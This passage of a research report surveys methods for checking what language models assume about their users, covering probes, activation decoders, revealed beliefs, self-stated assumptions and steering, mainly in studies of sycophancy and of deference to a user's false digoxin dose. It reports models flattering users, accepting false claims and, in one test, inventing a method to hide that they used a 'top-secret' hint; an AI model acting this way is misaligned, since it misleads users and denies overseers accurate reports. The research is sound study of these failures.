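When asked for its impression of the user, Llama-3.2-1B will almost certainly answer "competent", whether the experimenter has added a medical credential or "I'm new to this" to the message. The manipulation check will therefore seem to have worked in the first case and failed in the second, but neither result shows whether the model registered the cue. With Gemma's "novice" or Llama 3.2's "child", the check can instead seem to work for cues of inexperience or youth and fail for cues of expertise or adulthood.

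A default answer also undermines the check when the result is null, which is when the check should be most useful. If a credential changes neither the model's answer nor its rating of the user, the model may have missed the credential, or it may give everyone that rating. The experimenter needs to know how the model describes the user when the message contains no cue, so the worked experiment later in the report includes that condition.

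Probes have defaults too. In *What gives you away*, an informal study of Llama-3.2-3B, a probe for gender gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. Adding "as a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered it to only 0.50. Taken alone, the 0.50 suggests that the model had barely registered the word "mum". But probabilities are a misleading scale near 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to convert them to log-odds,

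$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which gives about 2.75 for the neutral message, 5.5 for the father and 0 for the mother. The two cues moved the probe equally far in opposite directions. Only the comparison with the neutral message reveals this.

The same calculation can help with a model's stated answer if the experimenter can see the probabilities of the possible replies. Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions they showed it, although half were invalid, but it usually gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid. By requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes", they raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. A model that always answers "novice" might likewise give that answer a smaller lead after reading a credential, and an experimenter who saw only the answer would miss the change.

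Larger models also differ in what they do without a cue. Cao and Huang gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4-Pro exam questions and asked how expert the user was, with five levels and "unknown" as options. For one set of school science questions, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 83% of the time, while DeepSeek always named a level. Both were right 16% to 22% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, because the questions alone revealed little about who was asking. After asking simulated users an average of 1.2 questions, the models were right at least 77% of the time.

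DeepSeek's guesses were also fairly consistent across runs, so repeating the check would not have revealed that they were guesses. GPT-4o might have answered just as confidently if the experimenter had asked for a rating from 1 to 10 without allowing "unknown" as an answer.

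## Direct questions compared with what later answers reveal

When Llama 3.2 calls a retired person a child, an experimenter can check whether it also treats the user as one by asking it for something else, such as a book recommendation. A picture book would suggest that it does, while a guide to pensions would suggest that "child" was only a default answer.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, turned this idea into a measurement. In one example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has probably assumed that the user is French, although nobody asked where the user was from. They call such an assumption a revealed belief. They used revealed beliefs to judge both direct questions and a new way of reading activations in Meta's chat models Llama-3.1-8B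 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

### Measuring a revealed belief

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $M$ the model and $A$ an attribute of the user, such as nationality. The researcher writes ordinary requests $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ whose answers should depend on the attribute. For nationality, these might include "What are good travel destinations near me?" and a question about where to renew a driver's license. The model answers each request in a separate continuation of the conversation,

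$$y_i = M([x; z_i])$$

and a judge, usually another language model, decides which value of the attribute each reply assumes. If $J(a \mid y_i)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the value $a$, the average over all the replies is

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(a \mid y_i)$$

and the revealed belief $A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$ is the value with the highest average. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They included "none of the above" among its options and repeated each question with the options in different orders.

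This definition does not depend on the user's real attributes. If the model treats a man as a woman, its revealed belief is "woman". This suits a study of deference, where what matters is the model's belief about the user.

Choi and colleagues' definition also allows a user report to be wrong about the model itself. Holmov and colleagues rule this out by treating the model's multiple-choice answers about its user as the belief. They asked about each attribute in at least four layouts, varying the wording and the order of the options, and on average 72% to 78% of the layouts produced the majority answer, depending on the model. But when asked whether the user had a school or a university education, Llama-3.1-8B chose "university" for 94% of conversations. By Holmov and colleagues' definition, the model therefore believes that nearly all its users went to university, while by Choi and colleagues'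 definition this is still a hypothesis, which an experimenter could test by looking at how the model explains things to them.

### Consistency and control

Choi and colleagues wanted to read the user model from activations and needed a way to judge the readings. Their test of consistency is whether $\hat{A}(h)$, the value a method reads from the activations $h$, matches the revealed belief, so that $\hat{A}(h(x)) = A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$.

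A method could pass by detecting something that only correlates with the belief, so another test checks for control. It changes the activations from $h$ to $h'$ until the method reads a different value, $a'$, and checks whether the model's replies to ordinary requests now assume $a'$. If the reading changes from "female" to "male", for example, the model's advice on formal clothes should change too.

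An experimenter can apply the consistency test to a model's report about its user by comparing the report with the assumptions in the model's other replies. The control test is harder to apply because editing the report does not change the state it is supposed to describe.

More than one representation could pass both tests. A model could store "cardiologist" in several forms, each of which predicts its replies and can change them. Choi and colleagues point out that the model's "true" internal representation of an attribute "may not even be a well-defined object", so they settle for a reading that predicts what the model will do, including after someone has altered its activations.

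### The conversations and the decoder

For their largest collection, SynthSys, Choi and colleagues used 80 attributes, such as marital status and how often the user exercises. A system prompt reveals the attribute ("The user is a mother of 2 children"), and the user then asks a question whose answer should depend on it. The researchers kept an example only if the model's replies revealed the intended value, and did so more strongly than with an empty system prompt. Without that comparison, a model that assumes every user is American would appear to have picked this up from the system prompt whenever the user was American.

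Only about 20% of the examples survived for Llama-3.1-8B and 26% for Llama-3.1-70B. Many of the rest may just have been poor examples. Still, the figures suggest that a model can often reply without revealing an attribute in its prompt.

The other two collections are less artificial. In SelfDescribe, invented users describe themselves in ways that hint at their gender, country, occupation or religion. One, for example, says they can't start the day without kimchi stew. The users then ask for a Wikipedia-style infobox about themselves. PRISM, which other researchers had collected, contains real conversations with chatbots and survey answers from the people who took part.

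To read the activations, the researchers trained a decoder, a second copy of the model that answers questions about what is going on in the first. They give it a row of question marks as a placeholder, replace the activations there with those from the user's message, and add a question in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder isn't given the text of the conversation. In SynthSys, it doesn't get the activations from the system prompt either, where the attribute is stated, so it has to rely on whatever the model carried over into the activations from the user's message.

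The decoder was trained on 74 of the 80 attributes. The other six, including gender and age group, were held out to test whether it could answer questions about attributes it had not been trained on.

They compared it with asking the model directly, using either a free-form question like "What gender do you think I am?" or a multiple-choice one. They averaged the multiple-choice results over several wordings and orders of the options.

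### How well direct questions worked

Direct questions often worked well, especially multiple-choice ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B may not have had enough training in refusing them. Asking tended to work less well for gender than for other attributes, which they put down to gender being more controversial to comment on.

On the real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B named the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' actual gender did. This is evidence that the decoder picks up what the model assumes about the user, which is not always correct.

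These results are encouraging for an experimenter who plans to ask, but they leave out the most important case, in which a model names an attribute of its user that it isn't using. The researchers kept only the SynthSys examples in which the model acted on the attribute, so the good scores show only that a model can usually name an attribute when it uses it. The 9 out of 10 for the cardiologist could be an example of the missing case. To find out how often this happens, one could put the direct questions to the model in the roughly four-fifths of examples that the researchers discarded for Llama-3.1-8B.

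The system prompts in SynthSys also make the direct question easy to answer. A model told that its user is a mother of two can answer "female" from the prompt, without access to its own workings.

### Refusing to say and having no belief

For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on real conversations was much larger. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the free-form question and 6% for the multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

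A score of 6% is too low to be explained by ignorance. Tossing a coin between "male" and "female" would be right for about half the men and women in the data, whatever the proportion of each. The model also couldn't have refused to answer, because the researchers began its reply with "The answer is" and compared the probabilities of the letters that could follow. It must have systematically favored wrong answers. Perhaps it chose "non-binary" for most users as the least presumptuous option.

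The free-form question allowed refusals. A model that refused half the time and otherwise guessed with a 50% chance of being right would score about 25%, close to Llama-3.1-70B's 26%. Other mixtures of refusals and guesses would also fit that score.

The direct questions failed with the 70B model, but it isn't clear that the model had a belief about the user's gender for them to bring out. The decoder's 47% is slightly worse than a coin toss. The model may still have had a belief that was often wrong, but Choi and colleagues could not check this because they found no suitable way to measure its revealed belief about gender in these conversations.

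An experimenter can distinguish a model that refuses to describe the user from one that has no belief about the user by counting refusals separately from wrong answers and making indirect requests in other branches of the conversation. If the model declines to describe the user but gives an apparent expert and an apparent novice different kinds of help, it has detected the difference. If neither its descriptions nor its help differ, the experimenter has no evidence of a belief, though the requests may not have been sensitive enough to reveal one.

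Small models seldom refuse multiple-choice questions about their users. In tests by Holmov and colleagues, fewer than 5% of answers were unusable on average, and the highest rate for any attribute was 14.4%, for political orientation in Llama-3.1-8B. Expertise is probably less sensitive than politics or gender, but a model may still avoid telling users directly that they are novices.

### Whether asking gets worse as models improve

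The suggestion that asking becomes less reliable as models become more capable is based on tests of two models from one family, on one attribute. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found the opposite trend in nine models, although the questions were about events rather than users.

Each model received 500 cases from each of three settings. In the first, it judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of the party game Werewolf and judged whether a given player was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments. The model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it had to say how likely something was, and in the other thirteen it had to make a decision, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds.

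Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case could account for all 16 responses. They call this number $z$, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For a yes/no decision $a_j$, they assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model says yes to that prompt and $\beta_j$ how strongly its decision depends on $z$. They estimated $z$ from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weak ones.

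For the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability had over 90% of the above-chance power of all the other responses combined to predict the model's decisions. Weak models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions much less accurately.

The two findings may be compatible. Training gives a chatbot no reason to avoid estimating the risk of kidney disease, but it may well discourage guessing a stranger's gender. As models improve, their answers could become more coherent on ordinary questions and more evasive on those that training discourages them from answering. If so, the experimenter's question about expertise should work fairly well in a capable model, provided the model treats it as an ordinary question.

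However, Smolin and Wilder's result is only about prediction. A model's stated probability can predict its decision because both follow from the same case description, even if they don't come from a single internal belief. In the same way, a model's description of its user can agree with its other replies without both coming from a single belief about the user.

They also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. When a model reasons before it answers, a check that branches off before the reasoning may therefore pick up a different opinion from the one behind the answer. Branching off after the reasoning avoids this, but by then the model may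 already have written its answer, which could influence its description of the user.

### Decoders that read well but control badly

A control test by Choi and colleagues shows why accurate descriptions are not enough. They built one decoder that reads activations from a single middle layer and another that reads from every layer. The two decoders named users' attributes about equally well.

To test whether the decoders could be used to control the model's replies, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to name a new value, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then let the model reply from the altered activations. With the decoder that used every layer, the replies generally changed as intended. With the single-layer decoder, the decoder's answer changed, but the model's replies changed much less. As with the two sets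 of vectors in Llama 2, a method that read an attribute well did not necessarily work well for changing the behaviour that depends on it.

In a further test, the researchers changed the model without using the decoder to choose the change. They identified groups of 8 to 26 neurons that influenced the model towards France, India or South Korea, and altered the activity of those neurons. This changed the country that the model put in the user's infobox, and both decoders tracked the change reasonably well.

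*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to make such decoders easier to check. The system first reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder has to answer from those alone. A person can then look up which concepts were active when the decoder gave a particular answer.

The system was trained on general web text and then on 78 of the 80 attributes in SynthSys, with gender and age held out for the test. After 36 million tokens of web text, the system was about as accurate on these two attributes as a decoder with access to the full activations. The information about the user that Llama-3.1-8B uses can therefore fit through a fairly narrow channel. But the concepts don't always look like a description of the user. For one man who asked about hormonal imbalances, they included the names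 "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues compared decoders of users' attributes with each other, not with direct questions. They compared decoders with direct questions in a different test, where they gave the model the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, the model tended to invent a clever method of its own, while the decoders often revealed the hint. A direct question can thus produce a made-up account as well as a refusal or a default.

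### Requests that bias the belief

Indirect requests also have a serious weakness. When Choi and colleagues added "Write a story about me in 3rd person" to real conversations, the Llama-3.1 models almost always wrote about a woman, whoever the user was. A researcher who relied on that request would have concluded that the models took nearly all their users to be women.

This was not a problem in SynthSys, because the system prompt was clear enough to outweigh any such tendency. The problem appeared when the clues were subtle, which is also when a researcher most needs an indirect measurement. For gender in Llama-3.1-8B, the team found two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox and one for an obituary. For the other attributes they took from PRISM, and for all attributes in the 70B model, they found no request free of heavy bias, so they used what the users had said about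 themselves in the survey.

A different method found the opposite default gender in the same model. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors they had trained on Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice answers, the result corresponded to a European man with a middle income. The conversations also differed, but the change in gender probably has a lot to do with how the researchers asked. The woman in the stories may not have been an assumption about the user. Perhaps the models tend to write stories about women, much as Claude may have been playing Alexei when it talked about its village.

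To guard against this, Choi and colleagues kept a real conversation only if the infobox and the obituary agreed on the user's gender. This removes cases where the wording of one request decided the result, but not cases where both requests are biased towards the same gender. If the model tends to write about men in both formats, the two will agree on "male" without any evidence from the user. Comparing the result with one from a conversation that contains no clues, as the researchers did for SynthSys, would account for that tendency.

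The infobox also shows that direct and indirect requests can overlap. In SelfDescribe, the researchers began the infobox for the model, up to "gender =", and left it to fill in the rest. That is nearly a direct question, in a format where a refusal would look out of place. Some of the advantage of indirect requests may come from the format rather than from being closer to ordinary behaviour.

A reply can suggest that the model holds a belief about the user even when the reply has another explanation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. A judge would reasonably say that such a reply assumed a Russian-speaking user. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated these replies with a tool that describes activations in words. The descriptions mentioned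 Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user's first language to be Russian. They led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

The model could have learned from these data to guess who was writing, or only to guess which language a prompt had come from. The descriptions suggest the first, but they are not fully reliable, because they usually get the theme right but sometimes invent details, such as a king the text never mentions. One advantage of the tool over Choi and colleagues' decoder is that its training doesn't require examples where researchers already know what the activations contain.

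### Indirect requests for the cardiologist

For the user who says "I am a cardiologist", the experimenter could replace the claim about the digoxin dose with an ordinary request. The model processes the credential exactly as it did in the original conversation, as in any separate branch. A judge decides whether each reply treats the user as a clinician. The experimenter also sends every request without the credential.

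Suppose that this is how often the replies treat the user as a clinician (the numbers are invented):

| Request | No credential | With credential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does digoxin work? | 20% | 55% | +35 |
| What should I read about digoxin? | 10% | 80% | +70 |
| What should I do if the heart rate drops too low? | 15% | 75% | +60 |
| Help me write up the digoxin dose in the chart. | 95% | 98% | +3 |

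The first three requests could come from a patient or a doctor. A patient might get a leaflet and advice to call the clinic, and a doctor might get a prescribing guideline and advice to withhold the next dose. For these requests, the credential raises the average rate from 15% to 70%. The request about the chart is like the story about "me", because it already implies a clinician. Including it would raise the baseline to 35% and reduce the apparent effect of the credential from 55 points to 42. An experimenter who used only that request would see a rate of 98% and might think the credential had worked perfectly.

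The requests can't include a test of whether the model agrees with the wrong dose, because that agreement is what the experimenter wants to explain. Using the model's acceptance of 2.5 mg a day as evidence that it treats the user as an authority would make the explanation circular.

The replies could also understate what the model has inferred about the user's expertise. A cautious model may tell everyone to call a doctor, including people it takes to be doctors. When the cue is technical vocabulary, the replies could overstate what the model has inferred, because it may answer in the same vocabulary without inferring anything about the user's skill.

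If the credential clearly changes the replies, it affects more than how the model describes the user when asked, so a revealed belief is better evidence than the 9 out of 10. However, it is still evidence about the answers to these requests, not the answer about the dose.

The requests may also need separate testing for each kind of cue. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages that opened with statements such as "I don't have much money" and tested them on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the user's attributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' score fell from 0.99 on the explicit statements to 0.43 on the conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. The researchers conclude that a model can represent a stated attribute quite differently from one it infers.

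The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 on those conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements. The first set of probes may have learned little more than the wording of the statements.

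## Asking for assumptions about the user before the reply

Indirect requests take many separate runs, and a judge has to interpret every reply. It takes less work to have the model write down its assumptions about the user and then reply, in one output. Because the assumptions and the reply come from the same run, chance differences between runs can't explain a mismatch between them. But the model has already written the assumptions when it replies, so they may influence the reply.

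In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) used this method to study social sycophancy, where a model affirms users' actions or feelings instead of assessing them honestly. They suspected that models do this because they wrongly assume that people who ask "am I in the wrong?" want reassurance more than information.

### Three descriptions or nine scores

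In one of their prompts, they ask the model for its "top three possible mental models of User A", each with a name, a description and a probability, followed by its reply to the user. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o's three mental models were "Frustration with Exclusivity" (0.5), "Justification-Seeking" (0.3) and "Rebellion Against Norms" (0.2). In three collections of messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions.

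In the other method, the model scores nine dimensions from 0 to 1, with a short explanation of each score, and again replies afterwards. The dimensions are split between two prompts. Five are kinds of support the user might want: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and practical help. The other four are how much the user is seeking validation, how much they are seeking objectivity, whether they are right ("user rightness"), and whether they have more information than the model ("user information advantage").

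None of the nine is expertise. The last two are the closest, but the average scores for different kinds of message suggest that neither would work well as a check on a credential:

| Message | Information advantage | Rightness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with another person | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| "Am I in the wrong?" post from Reddit | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Trivia question alone | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Trivia question, user suggests the right answer | 0.16 | 0.78 |
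| Trivia question, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Information advantage is high when users describe their own lives and low when they ask about trivia. GPT-4o gave 0.7 to a user whose boyfriend had deleted their photos, citing the user's "firsthand knowledge of the situation", which anyone would have about their own relationship. The cardiologist's advantage is general medical knowledge, so a model that is confident about the usual dose of digoxin might give the cardiologist a low score even if it treats the credential as real.

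The rightness score seems to mostly reflect the model's judgment of the claim, since in the trivia questions it is high when the suggested answer is correct and low when it is wrong. A high score for the cardiologist would therefore show that the model accepts 2.5 mg a day, which is the outcome the experimenter is trying to explain. Adding a separate score for how much the user knows about medicine in general would be better.

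### Agreement with human readers

Cheng and colleagues also had people judge users on the same dimensions, and compared the results using a measure called AUC. If $s_{\text{high}}$ is the model's score for a random message that people rated high on a dimension, and $s_{\text{low}}$ its score for one they rated low, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_{\text{high}} > s_{\text{low}})$$

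Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. For the three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, the average was about 0.72.

The scores behind that average vary widely. All three models scored at least 0.90 for emotional support, but only 0.59 to 0.71 for information advantage and 0.66 to 0.70 for rightness. Two smaller models scored much lower for information advantage, Llama-3.1-8B at 0.28 and Qwen-2.5-7B at 0.21, which means that they tended to rank users in the opposite order from people. An experimenter who tested the question on GPT-4o and then used it on Llama-3.1-8B could draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

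Even good agreement would show only that the model reads the message as people do, and people's reading depends on whom they think the message is for. For one set of questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, people said in 94% of their answers that the asker mainly wanted emotional support or reassurance. When another group imagined putting the same questions to an AI, they said this in only 58% of their answers. The two groups also got differently worded instructions, so the addressee may not explain the whole gap. But in a broader test, where the researchers labelled the text either a "message" or a "user message to an AI", people again expected more information and practical help from the AI.

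### How asking first changes the reply

To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a language model grade each reply from 1 to 5 on validation (comforting or endorsing the user), indirectness (hedging instead of giving a clear view) and framing (accepting the user's premises). Replies tended to be more validating when the score for emotional-support seeking was higher (average rank correlation 0.62), and more accepting of the user's premises when the score for rightness was higher (correlation 0.47).

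The correlation between the scores and the sycophancy of the replies doesn't show that the assumptions produced the sycophancy. A single assumption inside the model could have produced both the score and the reply. But a distressed message could also raise the score and the warmth of the reply independently, or the model could be keeping its reply consistent with the score it has just written.

The researchers then compared these replies with ones the model wrote without stating any assumptions. Sycophancy was "comparable or higher" when the model stated its assumptions first. This is reactivity, because asking about the user changed the behaviour the question was supposed to explain.

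In Armstrong's experiments, a single "Yes" or "No" was enough to shift a later answer. A model asked for its assumptions before it replies may have just written several sentences about how much the user needs comfort, and those sentences could shift its reply too.

Cheng and colleagues take the increase in sycophancy as a sign that the assumptions "actively shape downstream model behavior". That seems right for assumptions the model has written down. But writing an assumption down should have made little difference if the model had already been acting on it just as strongly. So where sycophancy rose, the replies that followed the question are a poor guide to how the model behaves when it isn't asked for its assumptions.

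The question alone might also affect the reply, whatever score the model gives, because asking how much the user is "seeking validation/support" suggests that the user may be seeking it. Researchers could test this by asking for scores on something irrelevant in the same format, such as how formally the user writes, or by changing the model's scores before it starts its reply. If the replies changed with the edited scores, the scores would matter. If not, the question or its format would be the likelier cause.

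For an experiment on deference, a general rise in agreement is less of a problem than it sounds. Let $A_1$ and $A_0$ be how often the model accepts the wrong dose with and without the credential, and let $A_1^q$ and $A_0^q$ be the same rates when the model has to rate the user first. The question biases the measured effect of the credential by

$$(A_1^q - A_0^q) - (A_1 - A_0)$$

Suppose the rates are 50% with the credential and 30% without it. If asking first adds 10 points to both, the credential's effect is still 20 points. But writing "9" for the cardiologist may make the model more agreeable, while writing "4" for an anonymous user may not. If asking first raised only the cardiologist's rate, to 65%, the effect would appear to be 35 points. We can't tell from the increase in sycophancy which of these would happen, because no one in those experiments varied a credential.

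### Asking repeatedly in long conversations

Earlier reports can influence later ones too. In simulated 20-turn conversations with an impressionable user, the models' scores for emotional support, companionship, belonging and information advantage rose over time. They rose more steeply when the researchers left all the earlier scores in the conversation history. An experimenter who asks for a score after every message should therefore remove the earlier scores from the transcript.

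In another version, the model gave its scores separately from its reply, and the trends were similar. This suggests that moving the question out of the main conversation and into a separate branch doesn't change the report much, though it doesn't show that the replies were unaffected.

A user report can also lag behind the conversation. In a set of ten-turn simulations, users told the model they wanted validation, then halfway through said they wanted objectivity. At the end, the models still scored them 0.39 higher on validation-seeking than users who had wanted objectivity from the start. This gap did not appear when users switched between wanting and not wanting emotional support. It might therefore matter whether the cardiologist mentions the credential in the first message or the tenth, so the experimenter should keep the timing the same in the check and the main experiment.

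### From scores to steering

Cheng and colleagues used probes and steering to test whether assumptions affect sycophancy when the model doesn't write them down. They first collected scores from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-3.3-70B for thousands of messages on each of the nine dimensions. They then ran Llama-3.3-70B on the messages, averaged its activations over all the tokens in each message, and trained probes to predict the scores from those averages. They trained one probe for each combination of dimension and scoring model, or 27 in total. They repeated the process with Llama-3.1-8B's activations, adding that model's own scores as a fourth source, and trained another 36 probes.

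On messages held back for testing, the probes explained an average of 64% of the variation in scores for the 70B model and 50% for the 8B model. Part of that could come from telling collections of messages apart, since trivia questions, for example, differ from posts about a marriage in both content and scores. So the researchers also measured how well the probes separated high scores from low ones within each collection. The average AUC was above 0.81 for the 70B model and above 0.72 for the 8B model. Probes trained on a single collection of advice questions did only slightly worse on the others.

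Next, they added a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to 300 messages, and compared each probe's output with its output when the sentence said "is not seeking" instead. Nearly all the probes' outputs shifted in the right direction. Since both versions mention emotional support, the phrase alone can't explain the difference. But the added sentence is an explicit instruction, and a probe that detects it may not detect an assumption the model makes without being told to.

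Finally, they used the probes' weights as steering vectors while the model wrote ordinary replies, without asking it about the user. Pushing towards the assumptions they expected to increase sycophancy, such as emotional-support seeking, generally made the replies more validating and less direct. Pushing towards the user wanting information or practical help made the replies less validating and the model slightly less willing to accept the user's premises. Pushing towards objectivity-seeking made the replies more indirect, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

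This is much better evidence than the correlations between scores and replies, because the model had no written scores to follow. The replies also lost little quality. Their ratings from a model trained to judge answers fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered with vectors trained directly on sycophancy.

The results for the two dimensions closest to expertise are mixed. Steering towards "the user has more information" increased validation and indirectness with six of seven probes and reduced both with the seventh. It had no consistent effect on whether the model accepted the user's premises, which is the closest of the three measures to deference. Steering towards "the user is right" tended to increase acceptance of premises, but the trend was statistically significant for only three of the seven probes. These trends are rank correlations across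 a few steering strengths, so even a correlation of 1 shows only that stronger steering moved the replies further, and the change could still be tiny.

It is also unclear how specific the vectors are. The scores expected to increase sycophancy tend to rise and fall together. Information advantage is high for stories about conflict and low for trivia, so its vector may partly point from trivia towards personal stories. Pushing a model in that direction could make it more comforting even if the model assumed nothing about who knew more.

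### Scores from other models

GPT-4o and Gemini answered the same question about the same user from the text alone. If Llama's scores drew on information about its own assumptions that isn't in the text, they should be better labels for its activations than the other two models' scores.

Their scores still trained usable probes. For the 70B model, Llama's own scores worked best, with an AUC of 0.85, not far above the overall level of 0.81. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Llama-70B's labels may fit the internal workings of Llama models better. However, the 70B model's scores were also the best labels for the 8B model, with an AUC of 0.81, clearly better than the 8B model's own. The 8B model may have stored useful information about its users that it reported poorly. Or the 70B model's scores may follow the text more consistently, which would make them easier to predict from any model's activations.

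Either way, the scores seem to reflect competent reading of the message more than information only the model has about itself. A later section covers tests for this kind of privileged access. In a manipulation check, a good reading may be enough to show that the credential is noticeable. It can't show that the model used the credential, just as GPT-4o's assessment of the cardiologist can't show what Llama did with the dose.

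The researchers also checked whether steering the models' activations changed the scores they stated. This is close to a direct test of a model's report about its user, since steering changes the state that the report is supposed to describe. The stated scores moved steadily in the expected direction for 17 of the 27 probes in the 70B model, but only 15 of the 36 in the 8B model. Information advantage was one of the two weak dimensions in the 70B model.

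Steering along the information-advantage direction usually changed how the model treated the user, but in the 70B model the score for that assumption did not reliably change with the steering. An experimenter who relied on the score could miss a change that had affected the reply. Alternatively, the score may be accurate, and the vector may mainly change the tone of the reply. In that case, the steering would not be evidence about the assumption either. Even the 17 successes could be cases of causal bypassing, like the steered age reports in Llama 3.2.

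Cheng and colleagues describe "LLMs' assumptions" as "intuitive shorthand", and they don't claim that what the models write down is a belief or an internal state, or that the scores are calibrated. They wanted to find something that could change the models' behaviour, and they did. A manipulation check needs the stronger claim that they chose not to make.

### Trivia and false beliefs about cancer

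Experiments on expertise usually measure whether the model accepts a false claim, and the steering worked much less well on that measure. The researchers tested it on trivia questions to which the user had added a right or wrong suggestion, and on Cancer-Myth, a set of patients' questions that contain false beliefs about cancer. The effects on the trivia questions were weak and inconsistent. On Cancer-Myth, only information advantage and objectivity-seeking were significantly related to performance, and the effects were small.

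Pushing Llama-70B towards "the user has more information" made its answers to plain trivia questions less accurate. The user had not suggested an answer to these questions, so the model had nothing to defer to. The push may just have interfered with recalling facts, which would not be very surprising if the vector partly points away from trivia and towards personal stories.

The researchers suggest that steering an assumption can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and that correcting a cancer myth takes precise knowledge. They also note that they scored the trivia answers by automatic text matching, which makes mistakes. Lack of knowledge can't be the only explanation, though, because steering Llama 2 towards "educated" made it abandon sums it had already got right. That experiment used a different model, and the user openly contradicted the model. The steering vector was also based on education,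 which is closer to expertise than having first-hand information about a situation.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that a model's assumptions about the user affect sycophancy in comforting replies, but poor evidence that they affect whether it accepts false statements. The evidence on comforting replies doesn't support using a model's rating of the user's expertise to explain why it agreed with a wrong dose.

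### A model trained to expect exploitation

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, asked the same questions of models they had trained to expect different motives from users. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about how people use AI. The documents for each copy were based on the same 1,625 scenarios but gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just getting a task done. In one scenario, researchers use AI for literature reviews. In the prosocial documents, they make findings accessible to peers and practitioners, while in the antisocial ones, they leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

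The models then answered 300 requests for advice, stating their assumptions about the user before each reply. In one request, a user who had done a lot for their husband that year asked if it would be wrong not to help negotiate a discount on his car repair. The original model wrote that the user felt unappreciated and was seeking balance. The antisocial model wrote that the user was treating the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage". Words related to manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage appeared in 36% of the antisocial model's sets of descriptions, and in at most 8% of any other model's.

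The antisocial model also rated users as less interested in objectivity, with an average score of 0.32 against 0.60 for the original model. It was still the least sycophantic model on all three measures, although by the reasoning behind the original study, lower ratings should go with more flattery. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different base model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the antisocial version again scored lowest on validation and framing.

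They also checked whether a model's stated beliefs about a user still went with a more validating reply to that user. These are the correlations:

| Model | Correlation with validation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Prosocial | 0.15 |
| Self-advancing | 0.34 |
| Task-focused | 0.35 |
| Antisocial | -0.02 |

Kumar and colleagues present this as a test of the earlier correlation of 0.62 between emotional-support seeking and validation. But the structured question they describe covers only validation-seeking, rightness, information advantage and objectivity-seeking. They also don't say which belief the figures in the table are based on, though it is most likely validation-seeking. The 0.31 is therefore hard to compare with the 0.62, but the five models can still be compared with one another.

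With 300 requests, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.11. The antisocial model's result is therefore compatible with no relationship or a very weak one, and it is clearly different from the original model's. The drop from 0.31 to 0.15 after prosocial training is less certain.

A correlation can also fall for a dull reason. If $b$ is how much validation rises for each unit of the stated belief, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the spreads of the belief and of validation, then

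$$r = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y}$$

A model that gives nearly all users the same score has a small $s_x$, and therefore a small correlation, even if $b$ hasn't changed. Comparing the slopes or the spreads would show whether this happened. The antisocial model's replies did still vary with its belief that the user was right, which had a correlation of 0.35 with validation, compared with 0.28 in the original model.

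The antisocial model may still detect when a user wants reassurance but no longer provide it. If it treats the wish for comfort as attempted manipulation, it is unlikely to comfort the user. Its report about the user could then be as accurate as the original model's but predict a different reply.

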